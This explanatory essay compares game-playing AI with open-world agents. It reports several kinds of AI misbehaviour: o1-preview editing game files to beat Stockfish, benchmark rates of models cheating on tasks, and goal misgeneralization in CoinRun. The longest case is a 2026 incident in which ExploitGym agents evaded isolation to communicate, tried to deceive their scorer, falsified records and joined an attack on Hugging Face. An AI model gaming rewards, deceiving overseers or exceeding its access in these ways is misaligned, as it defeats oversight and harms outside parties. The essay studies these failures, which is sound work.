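Suppose an enemy piece that has not moved is either a Bomb or a Captain, with a probability of 50% each. If it is a Captain, the opponent moves it with a probability of 20% each turn. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) After one turn in which it stays still,

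*b′*(Bomb) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.556

After five such turns the probability is 75.3%. If the piece ever moves, the probability drops to zero.

Suppose the player has a Colonel beside this piece. Capturing a Captain would raise the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and losing the Colonel to a Bomb would lower it by 8. The player could also sacrifice a Scout, a weak piece worth 1 point, to find out what the enemy piece is, and then attack with the Colonel only if it is a Captain.

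| Turns the piece has stayed still | Probability of a Bomb | Attack with the Colonel | Send the Scout first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | +1.0 points | +4.0 points |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.0 points | +3.4 points |
| 5 | 75.3% | −3.6 points | +1.5 points |

The piece stands on the same square in every row, but attacking it directly is worthwhile at the start and a mistake five turns later. A network that received only the current board as input could not distinguish these cases. Sending the Scout is the best choice in every row, even though it captures nothing, because the information gained is worth more than the Scout.

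The 20% is the weak point in this calculation because it depends on the opponent's habits. An opponent who expects such reasoning can leave Captains in place so that they look like Bombs, and then a piece's staying still is no evidence that it is a Bomb. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain that the value of a move therefore depends partly on what the players would have done in situations that never arose. Strong players also have to act unpredictably. The researchers' Stratego program, Ataraxos, surrounds its Flag with Bombs in only about two thirds of games, since an opponent who knew that it always did so would know where to look.

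### Stratego without search

Hidden information at first caused more trouble for search than for networks that pick their moves directly. The best poker programs used search methods whose computation grows with the number of possibilities the players cannot rule out. In Texas hold'em, a player can hold only 1,326 pairs of cards, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces. DeepMind (2022) concluded that game-tree search could not scale to Stratego and built a program, DeepNash, that plays without it.

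*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepNash learned from scratch by playing against itself. In games like Stratego, simple self-play can cycle between strategies, as when a rock-paper-scissors player learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. To prevent this, the training method penalized DeepNash for moving too far from a reference policy. Once the policy settled, it became the new reference, and the process repeated. DeepNash's input includes the last 40 moves, from which the network can infer information about the hidden pieces without computing a belief state.

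DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs and 42 of 50 against people on Gravon, an online games site. DeepMind reported that this put it among the site's three highest-ranked players of all time. Sokota and colleagues think the result against humans is weaker than it looks. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because they built a rival program, but later games support their criticism. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Perolat and colleagues' own claim of "human expert level" fits this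 record well.

Two newer programs have gone further without search. Sokota and colleagues tested one of them on Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. It played without search because their search method was not ready when the matches began. The network won 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players. Its narrowest win was 26 to 21, with 3 draws, against Pim Niemeijer, who was ranked first. That result could easily have been luck, but the other two wins were clearer, at 29 to 17 and 36 to 12.

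The other program plays Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only their own squares and those next to them. Each player tries to find and capture the other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a small transformer for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games over two months on the public ladder, and won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. The game allows only half a second per turn, which suits a network better than a human.

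Straka and colleagues also looked inside the network for something like a belief state. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a calculation. The researchers divided the board into 64 patches and checked which patch one of these heads weighted most. After the two armies had met, but before the enemy base came into view, that patch contained the base in 32% of turns and was within one patch of it in 79%. Random guesses would achieve 1.6% and 12%. This shows that the network can narrow down the location of something it has never observed, though the researchers caution that they have not established whether this head influences its moves.

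### What search adds

Ataraxos shows that search can work in Stratego. Alongside its move network, it uses a belief network, which Sokota and colleagues trained on self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, the belief network generates complete arrangements that fit what the player has observed. For each candidate move, Ataraxos then plays out possible continuations from these arrangements, using the move network for both sides, and averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches. It shifts probability towards the moves that did best, while penalizing large departures from the move network's original probabilities, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

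In the main match, the program searched with 1,000 playouts of up to 40 moves each, which took a little over a second per turn. It played Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in July 2025. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that *Nature* published the study in its October 1, 2026 issue.

| Game | Program | Search at play | Opponents | Wins–losses–draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
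| Stratego | DeepNash | no | players at the 2023 world championship | 19–9–0 |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | yes | Pim Niemeijer | 15–1–4 |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | yes | players at the 2025 world championship | 38–2–0 |
| Barrage | Ataraxos, network alone | no | Pim Niemeijer | 26–21–3 |
| Barrage | Ataraxos | yes | Pim Niemeijer | 31–14–5 |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' network | no | the two top-rated humans | 221–85–0 |

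The two Barrage series against Niemeijer come closest to directly testing how much search helps against a top human. Counting draws as half, Ataraxos scored 55% without search and 67% with it, although by the second series Niemeijer had had 50 games to study its style. In full Stratego, the move network alone was rated 2095 and the full system 2218, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 67%. The network also beat the best earlier program at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game, and search increased its winning margin by about a third.

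When Sokota and colleagues replaced the search's learned beliefs about the hidden pieces with beliefs that would be correct against an opponent moving at random, the rating fell to 2148. That was still higher than the rating of the network alone, so even a poor guess about the hidden pieces helped somewhat. Removing the penalty for departing from the move network lowered the rating much more, to 1733. The playouts assume that the opponent plays exactly as Ataraxos would, and without the penalty the search exploited quirks in Ataraxos's play that real opponents didn't share.

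Search has also succeeded in fog-of-war chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a search-based program that beat the best human players.

As in chess, a network can therefore reach a very high level in games with hidden information without search, and search makes it stronger. The fact that agents cannot see everything is not enough reason for optimists to expect them to fail.

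### A list of what might be hidden

Stratego has 10³³ arrangements, but the player knows what kind of thing is hidden. Each enemy piece is one of twelve types, and the rules fix the number of each, so the belief network only has to assign probabilities to those types. The player also knows every move the opponent could make and that the opponent wants to win. The belief network learned to guess the pieces' identities because the simulator can reveal them during training.

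The designers of these programs also knew which parts of the past would matter, so they chose what to record instead of leaving that to the networks. They gave DeepNash the last 40 moves. Straka and colleagues' network receives the location of the enemy base once it has been seen, and 512 turns of figures from a public scoreboard that shows the size of the opponent's army and territory. Ataraxos receives selected features of the game's history.

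An agent in an open-world task may not know which variables matter, and the belief formula cannot be used to find them. Suppose an online shop's sales halve overnight, and the agent running it considers only two explanations, its own price rise and a competitor's discount, which it thinks are equally likely. It estimates a 2% chance that a price rise would cause so sharp a drop, and a 1% chance that a discount would. The update gives 67% to the price rise and 33% to the discount. The actual cause is a broken payment page, which gets no probability because the agent didn't consider it. The agent could notice that neither explanation fits well, since together they gave the drop a probability of only 1.5%, but the formula would not help it think of the payment page.

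The Stratego and Generals.io results show that networks can learn to estimate unknown values of known variables. Pessimists can fairly cite the results as evidence of that skill, but not as evidence that an agent would notice a missing variable.

### Agents that have to find out

Language models have an advantage over a Stratego network in dealing with hidden information, because they can suggest a cause that nobody listed for them. They also keep their history as text, although how much they retain depends on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. They still have to recognize that they are missing information and look for it, as a Stratego player does by sending a Scout ahead.

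*Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) tests this in text-based simulations where part of the state is hidden and actions do not always have the expected effect. The paper introduces InfoSeeker, a planner that makes a language model deliberately gather information while it works on a task. It reports that the model found out more, planned better and succeeded sooner. If an added instruction to investigate helps this much, the models were probably investigating too little without it, which a harness can help correct without changing the network.

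It is harder to know when to stop looking. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a language model must recover the contents of a document it can't see. Each query returns passages that are similar enough to it, or nothing if there are none. An exact belief state would need a probability for every set of passages the model might still be missing, and a document with only 50 passages has about 10¹⁵ such sets. The benchmark therefore has the model estimate how complete its information is, so that a user can decide whether to let it continue.

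Three open-weight reasoning models from 2025 scored between 11.6% and 57.6% for completeness, depending on the test conditions. One condition gave the model information about its own gaps, to set an upper bound on what better beliefs could achieve. Newer models may well do better. But the benchmark can calculate these scores only because its designers have the whole document and can count the passages the model missed. Someone who asks an agent to find every risk in a business deal has no complete list to check the answer against.

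## A fixed objective and many possible goals

The rules of chess determine the result of every game. Training can therefore reward a program for the same result that counts in a tournament, and a computer can score millions of games without human review.

Even in chess, training on a substitute for winning can mislead. Miłosz and colleagues found that extra training on puzzles weakened their network's play, which they could tell from the results of its games. In open-world work, the substitute is often all that developers can measure. A company might train a support agent on customers' ratings because it can't measure directly whether the agent solved their problems. If the agent earned high ratings without solving those problems, the company would have no equivalent of game results to reveal it.

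### A coin at the end of the level

A reward can be exactly right and still leave open which goal an agent learns. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents generalize. A character starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only source of reward, and a program can generate as many levels as are needed for training.

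Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play a video game from pixels in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In every training level, a coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places within reach, without training the agents further. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

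Training gave the agent no way to distinguish the intended reward *R*, for touching the coin, from a hypothetical reward *R′*, for reaching the right-hand end. The two were equal in every training level, so a network that had learned to pursue *R′* still received the full intended reward. More levels of the same kind would have changed nothing. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

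The score alone may not show whether an agent was seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often a player gets the coin merely in passing, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from being better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other set-ups.

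| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin always at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | one yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

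In the last game, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key was a good habit while keys were scarce, though it was never the same as opening chests. An agent can therefore learn a substitute goal even if it doesn't perfectly match the real one in training.

A single agent can even contain two different substitutes for the rewarded goal. The CoinRun agents had a policy, which chose the moves, and a value estimate, which training used to improve the policy. The reward was only ever for the coin, but the value estimate was highest when the character stood just in front of the end wall, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy took the character straight through it in all 114 cases, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

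Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill by comparing how well an agent's path is explained by a policy heading for some goal and by a policy without one. They diagnose goal misgeneralization when the reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a path that led to the goal's old location, and 6.7% for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. By the same distinction, KataGo's losses to the ring attack look like failures of skill, since its network misjudged who was winning.

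In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These results are reasonable evidence that a little variety in training can help a lot. But the researchers knew what to vary because they had created the coincidence between the coin and the wall themselves. Someone training an agent to run a business would have to guess which features of the training tasks happen to accompany success.

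Chess largely avoids the difficulty because its training games separate winning from other goals a network could in principle learn, such as capturing as many pieces as possible. A player can capture many pieces and still get checkmated, and training counts every such game as a loss.

The CoinRun result applies to other systems only in a limited sense. The networks were small and trained from scratch, and nobody could tell them the goal, whereas a user can ask a language model to fetch the coin. The logical point that a perfect training record may fit several goals still applies, but finding out how often modern agents learn the wrong one requires experiments on those agents.

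### Winning without playing

A CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin moves, while other agents score well in ways their designers never intended. Researchers call this second problem *specification gaming* or reward hacking.

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (February 2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against the chess engine Stockfish. The models entered their moves through the computer running the game and had general access to it. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned in writing before it acted, attempted to cheat in 37% of its games, for example by changing the record of the game. In one losing position, it reasoned that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025).

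DeepSeek R1 also cheated without prompting, but according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lacked such training in reasoning, tried to cheat only after a hint that normal play would fail. Chess.com's *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* reports that the release version of o1 did not cheat. The rate for o1-preview also varied. It cheated in all five runs of Palisade's first trial, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*.

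The main objection is that the set-up invited cheating. BGR's *ChatGPT o1 Hacked A Chess Game To Cheat Against A Better Opponent* points out that the instructions didn't ask either side to play by the rules. Palisade's own researchers suspected that describing the opponent as "powerful" was enough to make o1-preview cheat. No language model of the time could beat Stockfish honestly, so a model that took the instruction to win literally could obey it only by cheating. But chess has well-known rules, and a request to win a game normally implies following them. Most models also kept playing normally under Palisade's default instructions, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation.

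The model's access to the computer mattered as much as the wording. In *Game Arena* (2026), a competition between language models, the software checks that every chess move is legal. A model that proposes an illegal move has to try again, and it loses the game if it keeps failing. DeepMind's chess network had even less freedom, since the program around it offered only legal moves. In Palisade's experiment, the rules of chess were the same, but the model could take any action its access to the computer allowed, not just chess moves.

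Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tested the objection about wording on newer models. They repeated a chess evaluation from Goodhart Labs that differs from Palisade's but has the same basic structure. The agent plays against Stockfish and cheats if it asks a chess engine available on the same system for help. The original instructions describe a test of the agent's ability "to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, to describe a test of the agent's chess ability with other players.

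| Model | Cheated under the original wording | Cheated under the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 games, but Astra's drop from 18 games to 3 is far too large to be due to chance. Much of the cheating in this kind of experiment evidently depends on setting a task that can't be done by playing honestly.

Phan and colleagues also built their own chess and Go tests, in which the agent starts from a favourable position against another language model and so has a fair chance of winning honestly. The tests are part of a benchmark with ten categories of task, from mathematical research to drawing. Each task implies that the agent should do its own work but contains a clue to some way of avoiding it. An agent that notices the clue counts as cheating only if it acts on it.

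| Model | Cheating in board games | Average over ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

(One category measures flattery of the user's opinions on a sliding scale, so the averages are not quite percentages of tasks.)

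Testing a model only on board games reveals little about how it behaves elsewhere. DeepSeek's model never cheated at chess or Go, but its average cheating rate across all the tests was among the highest.

The averages probably overstate how often agents cheat when honest work can succeed. Phan and colleagues tried to make every task look achievable, but some can't be passed honestly. In one, the agent has to count the pieces of a jigsaw, and the checking program accepts only a planted number unrelated to the picture. In another, it has to write something at least as good as a rival's work, and the grader marks anything except a near copy as worse. Such tasks partly measure what an agent does after honest work has repeatedly failed.

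A plain reminder helped some models a great deal. Telling the models to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work lowered Astra's average from 47% to 4%, though Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose slightly, from 75% to 80%. This supports critics who say that Palisade should have stated the rules. But their objection is weaker outside the laboratory, because people who delegate work seldom list everything they don't want done and expect common sense to cover it.

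Some critics suspect that models cheat in such tests because they recognize them as tests. Agents cheated in 74.6% of cases when they said they suspected someone was testing their honesty, compared with 62.3% when they did not. This difference fits the critics' explanation, but agents may also suspect a test more often in tasks where cheating is easy.

The way developers train reasoning models seems to contribute to the problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning, which often uses automatic checks as rewards, substantially increased specification gaming. So did letting a model reason for longer. Because the researchers could not see how companies had trained their models, they could not tell whether training had rewarded particular tricks that the models then used elsewhere, or had produced a general style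 of reasoning that leads to such tricks.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill in computer attacks. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI then gave access to METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and to a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

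Mistakes in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had these tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack seems to have grown out of the agents' effort to understand and deceive the scorer, and was not mainly an attempt to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the required proof for any task, but they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject proof they had not obtained as intended. They therefore put much of their joint work into deceiving it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check they expected, so the agents could have had full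 marks without attacking anyone.

In a game like chess, nobody gains by investigating how the result is decided, because the rules state it. An agent in an open-world task usually has to guess what will count as success. If it pursues success as the scorer defines it, information about the scorer becomes valuable. In the incident, the search for such information led agents to join an attack, even though their written reasoning shows they recognized it as outside their assigned tasks.

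The agents' goal is less clear. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, in order to give the group information. An agent interested only in its own score would not have taken that risk. Wijk and colleagues also had to infer motives from a limited record. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential material. They had about 1,300 complete transcripts, too many to read, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified.

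Pessimists can cite the incident as a case in which agents pursuing a score harmed an outside party. The conditions were unusual, though, because the agents had been assigned to attack software, the same kind of action that caused the harm, and many had no honest way to succeed. Impossible tasks also played a large part in the chess experiments. But an agent doing ordinary work will sometimes be given an impossible task too, and its user may not know that the task is impossible.

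### What an agent with many goals must know

A chess network only ever has one goal, while a general agent gets a new one with every request and may need many steps to reach it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach such varied, multi-step goals well must have learned how its environment works.

The model is a decision process without a reward. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. These probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

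The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of *n* such goals has depth *n*. The agent may also be given a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". Its policy chooses an action based on the history and the goal, and always chooses the same action for the same input. The agent has a maximum failure rate *δ* if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

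The theorem says that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can work out an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a robot stands in front of a sticky door that opens in 30% of attempts and swings shut again each time. The observer doesn't know this figure. The robot will push the door ten times, and it meets its goal if it presses a green button first and the door then opens at most *k* times, or if it presses a red button first and the door then opens more than *k* times.

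| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Button a perfect agent presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | red |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | red |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | green |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | green |

The robot has to press a button before it touches the door, so its choice can depend only on information it already has. An observer who tries each value of *k* in turn sees the choice switch to green at three openings out of ten, and concludes that the door opens about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action reveals the whole transition rule. Because the observer learned the rule entirely from the policy's choices, the policy must have contained that information.

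The bound shows how the accuracy depends on the agent's abilities.

| True probability | Depth of goals *n* | Failure rate *δ* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 | 10% | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 501 | 10% | 3.3 points |
| 50% | 51 | 90% | 31.6 points |
| 50% | 501 | 90% | 10.0 points |
| 1% | 51 | 10% | 2.1 points |

Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. But in the last row, the error of 2.1 percentage points is larger than the 1% probability itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that the event can happen at all. In a business, such a rare event might matter more than all the common ones.

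An agent with a single goal needs to know much less. If the robot's only goal is to get through the door, and there is no other way out, it should keep pushing whether the door opens 5% or 95% of the time. Its policy is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues note that recovering the complete transition rule therefore requires the best policy for several goals. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next state need not have learned any of the transition probabilities.

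The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a chess network contains a world model. The network may still have one, and the signs of look-ahead that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in Leela suggest that it represents at least some future moves. But its strength at chess would not prove that it has a world model, whereas competence at many different goals would.

Richens and colleagues also tested an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover it. The model they extracted from it was still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, at least in very small worlds.

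Optimists can use the theorem to argue that training a general agent for the real world must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the real world, a point also made in the paper. Pessimists can reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that an agent that learns those has, in principle, enough knowledge to pursue any other goal in the same environment, including harmful ones. The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains this information, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan and whether it would pursue those other goals. Separate theorems address whether capable agents would tend to seek power.

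The theorem also doesn't show that knowledge carries over from one environment to another, because it covers only new goals in the same environment. An agent that could achieve any goal on a Stratego board would have to understand Stratego, but it might know nothing about shops. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge, in particular of what causes what.

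### What full observability leaves out

The agent in the theorem sees everything, so it never has to work out what state it is in. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the assumption and also allows agents that choose at random, provided they fail less than 50% of the time. (At 50%, an agent could choose between the two buttons by coin toss every time and reveal nothing.) He shows that an observer can still recover the probabilities, even if all states look alike to the agent.

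Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and explains that the goals still refer to the true states. In the door example, a robot that couldn't see or feel whether the door had opened could still press the better button and then wander at random, pushing the door whenever it was in front of it. With unlimited time it would make its ten pushes, and it would achieve the goal as often as possible without ever knowing that it had. It needs to know the door's probability to choose the button, but it doesn't need to keep track of anything afterwards. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered, and that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, even a perfect agent would not have to know the underlying world.

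Real requests usually depend on time and on what someone can observe. For example, a shop owner might want sales to recover this month and judge by the accounts. The extended theorem does not show that an agent must know why sales fell to satisfy the owner. The agent might do well by learning which actions tend to improve the accounts, but this could stop working when the hidden cause changes.

Both versions of the theorem also assume several convenient features of games: a finite set of states, fixed probabilities, and goals that specify exactly which outcomes count as success. The owner who asks for satisfied customers hasn't specified which outcomes count. Until someone does, the agent's failure rate *δ* on that request has no definite value, and the bound can't be applied.

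## Cheap simulation and the step to physical machines

An agent with a clearly defined goal still has to learn how to reach it, usually through very many attempts. In games, these attempts are quick and easy to run because a *simulator*, a program that applies the transition rule, can replace the world. A chess simulator is exact, since a checkmate in the program is a real checkmate. A simulated drone only resembles a real one, and a network that learns to fly it may come to depend on the simulation's inaccuracies.

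### What a simulator provides

One benefit of simulation is speed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or about 1,360 games per second, on 5,000 of Google's specialized AI processors. AlphaZero searched 800 simulated lines of play before each move. With 80 moves in a typical game, that comes to nearly 3 trillion lines.

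Such a search also depends on exact resets. The program makes a move, examines what follows, and puts every piece back where it was. A company can't announce a merger, watch how its staff react, and return to the day before the announcement.

Running many copies of a simulation at once speeds up training even when each copy is slow. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 without using search. The training software ran each game at roughly half normal speed because that let the same machines run more than twice as many games. OpenAI (2019) puts the program's total experience at about 45,000 years of play, or about 250 years for each day of training. At half speed, gaining 250 years of play a day requires around 180,000 games running at once.

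An untrained network plays terribly, but in a simulator it can lose millions of games without harming anyone, breaking anything, or costing more than the electricity.

In self-play, the learner also gets an opponent that improves along with it, so the games seldom become hopeless or too easy. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against a more elaborate league of opponents. As Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the league included "exploiters", some of which trained only to beat the current main agents and so exposed weaknesses that the main agents could correct.

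In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of experience two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the agent from ever playing competently. Developers who train an agent through real attempts rather than simulated ones have far less experience to work with, so they would want to reuse all of it. The effect of reuse depends on the algorithm, though, and AlphaStar's training used its data twice.

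### The price of a real attempt

The best-known game systems trained on very different kinds of material, but all of them used amounts that only computers could supply.

| System | Training material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games against itself | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million games against itself | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games against itself | 34 hours |
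| OpenAI Five | about 45,000 years of play | 180 days, spread over 10 months |
| AlphaStar | 971,000 human games, then 16,000 simultaneous games for each of 12 agents | 44 days for the league |
| DeepMind's search-free chess network | 15.3 billion move ratings by Stockfish | 8,864 days of rating on one processor |

AlphaStar's play can be converted into years as well. The technology site bit-tech quotes DeepMind's figure of up to 200 years per agent for an earlier league that ran for 14 days. For the 44-day league, the training speed that Vinyals and colleagues report implies roughly 1,100 years per agent. (Each agent's training processed 50,000 steps per second and used each step twice, and the steps were on average 0.37 seconds of play apart.)

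The last row of the table shows most clearly how much time simulation saves. At 50 milliseconds each, 15.3 billion ratings would take one processor about 24 years, or a thousand processors nine days. If each rating instead required an hour-long real trial, such as a delivery or a sales call, the total would be about 1.7 million years. A thousand robots working day and night would still need 1,700 years.

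The calculation assumes that the learner starts with nothing and that every example must come from its own real attempts. Neither assumption holds for most current systems, which start from what people have already done, so the calculation doesn't prove that the methods behind game-playing AI will never work outside a simulator.

AlphaStar shows how much this can save. Before it played against itself, its network learned to imitate the people in those 971,000 recorded games. At about ten minutes each, the recordings amount to 18 years of play, a tiny fraction of the self-play that followed. Yet imitation alone made AlphaStar better than 84% of ranked human players. In a simplified experiment, removing all the human data lowered its rating from 1,540 to 149, below that of the easiest computer opponent built into StarCraft II. Even the chess network benefited from people, since the positions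 that Stockfish rated came from human games and so were the kind that arise in practice.

Human data also has limits. Learning from human games got AlphaStar only into the top 16% of players, and it needed the league, with its centuries of simulated play, to reach the top 0.2%. StarCraft II records every click and the result of every game, while businesses keep much poorer records of what their managers considered, what they did and whether it worked.

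Developers can also run most of the attempts in a simulator and use real-world data only to correct the simulator. OpenAI did something similar when it used the training system behind OpenAI Five to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. All of the training took place in simulation, and the physical hand could then do the task. The best-documented example is a racing drone.

### How Swift learned to race

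In drone racing, pilots steer small aircraft through gates at more than 100 kilometres per hour, watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) presents an autonomous racer called Swift. The track had seven square gates and a 75-metre lap, and a race lasted three laps.

Swift has two parts. The first combines camera images with readings from motion sensors to estimate where the drone is and how it is moving. The second is a control policy, a small neural network that receives 31 numbers:

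- 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation
- 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners
- 4 for the previous command

Swift's policy outputs the total thrust and the desired rate of rotation around each of three axes. It has about 21,000 parameters, compared with the chess network's 270 million, and takes 8 milliseconds to run once. Swift doesn't compare possible flight paths while the drone is in the air, so it is search-free in the same sense as the chess network.

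The researchers first wrote a simulator from the known physics of flight. At its core is Newton's law:

acceleration = (propeller lift + air forces) / mass + gravity

The lift of each propeller grows with the square of its speed. Drag and other air forces are harder to derive, so the researchers fitted a formula to measurements from real flights on the track. The simulator also reproduced how a draining battery slows the motors, and it predicted the commands to individual motors with an error of less than 1%.

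Next came training by trial and error. A hundred simulated drones flew at once, in episodes of at most 1,500 steps, each starting at a random gate. At every step the policy received the reward

*r* = *r*(progress) + *r*(view) + *r*(smoothness) − *r*(crash)

The first term of the reward is proportional to the distance gained towards the next gate. The second rewards keeping that gate in the camera's view, and the third favours smooth commands. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the episode. Unlike in chess, the learner gets immediate feedback on whether it is getting closer to its goal. After 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one desktop workstation, the policy could race in the simulator. The training algorithm was the same one used for OpenAI Five.

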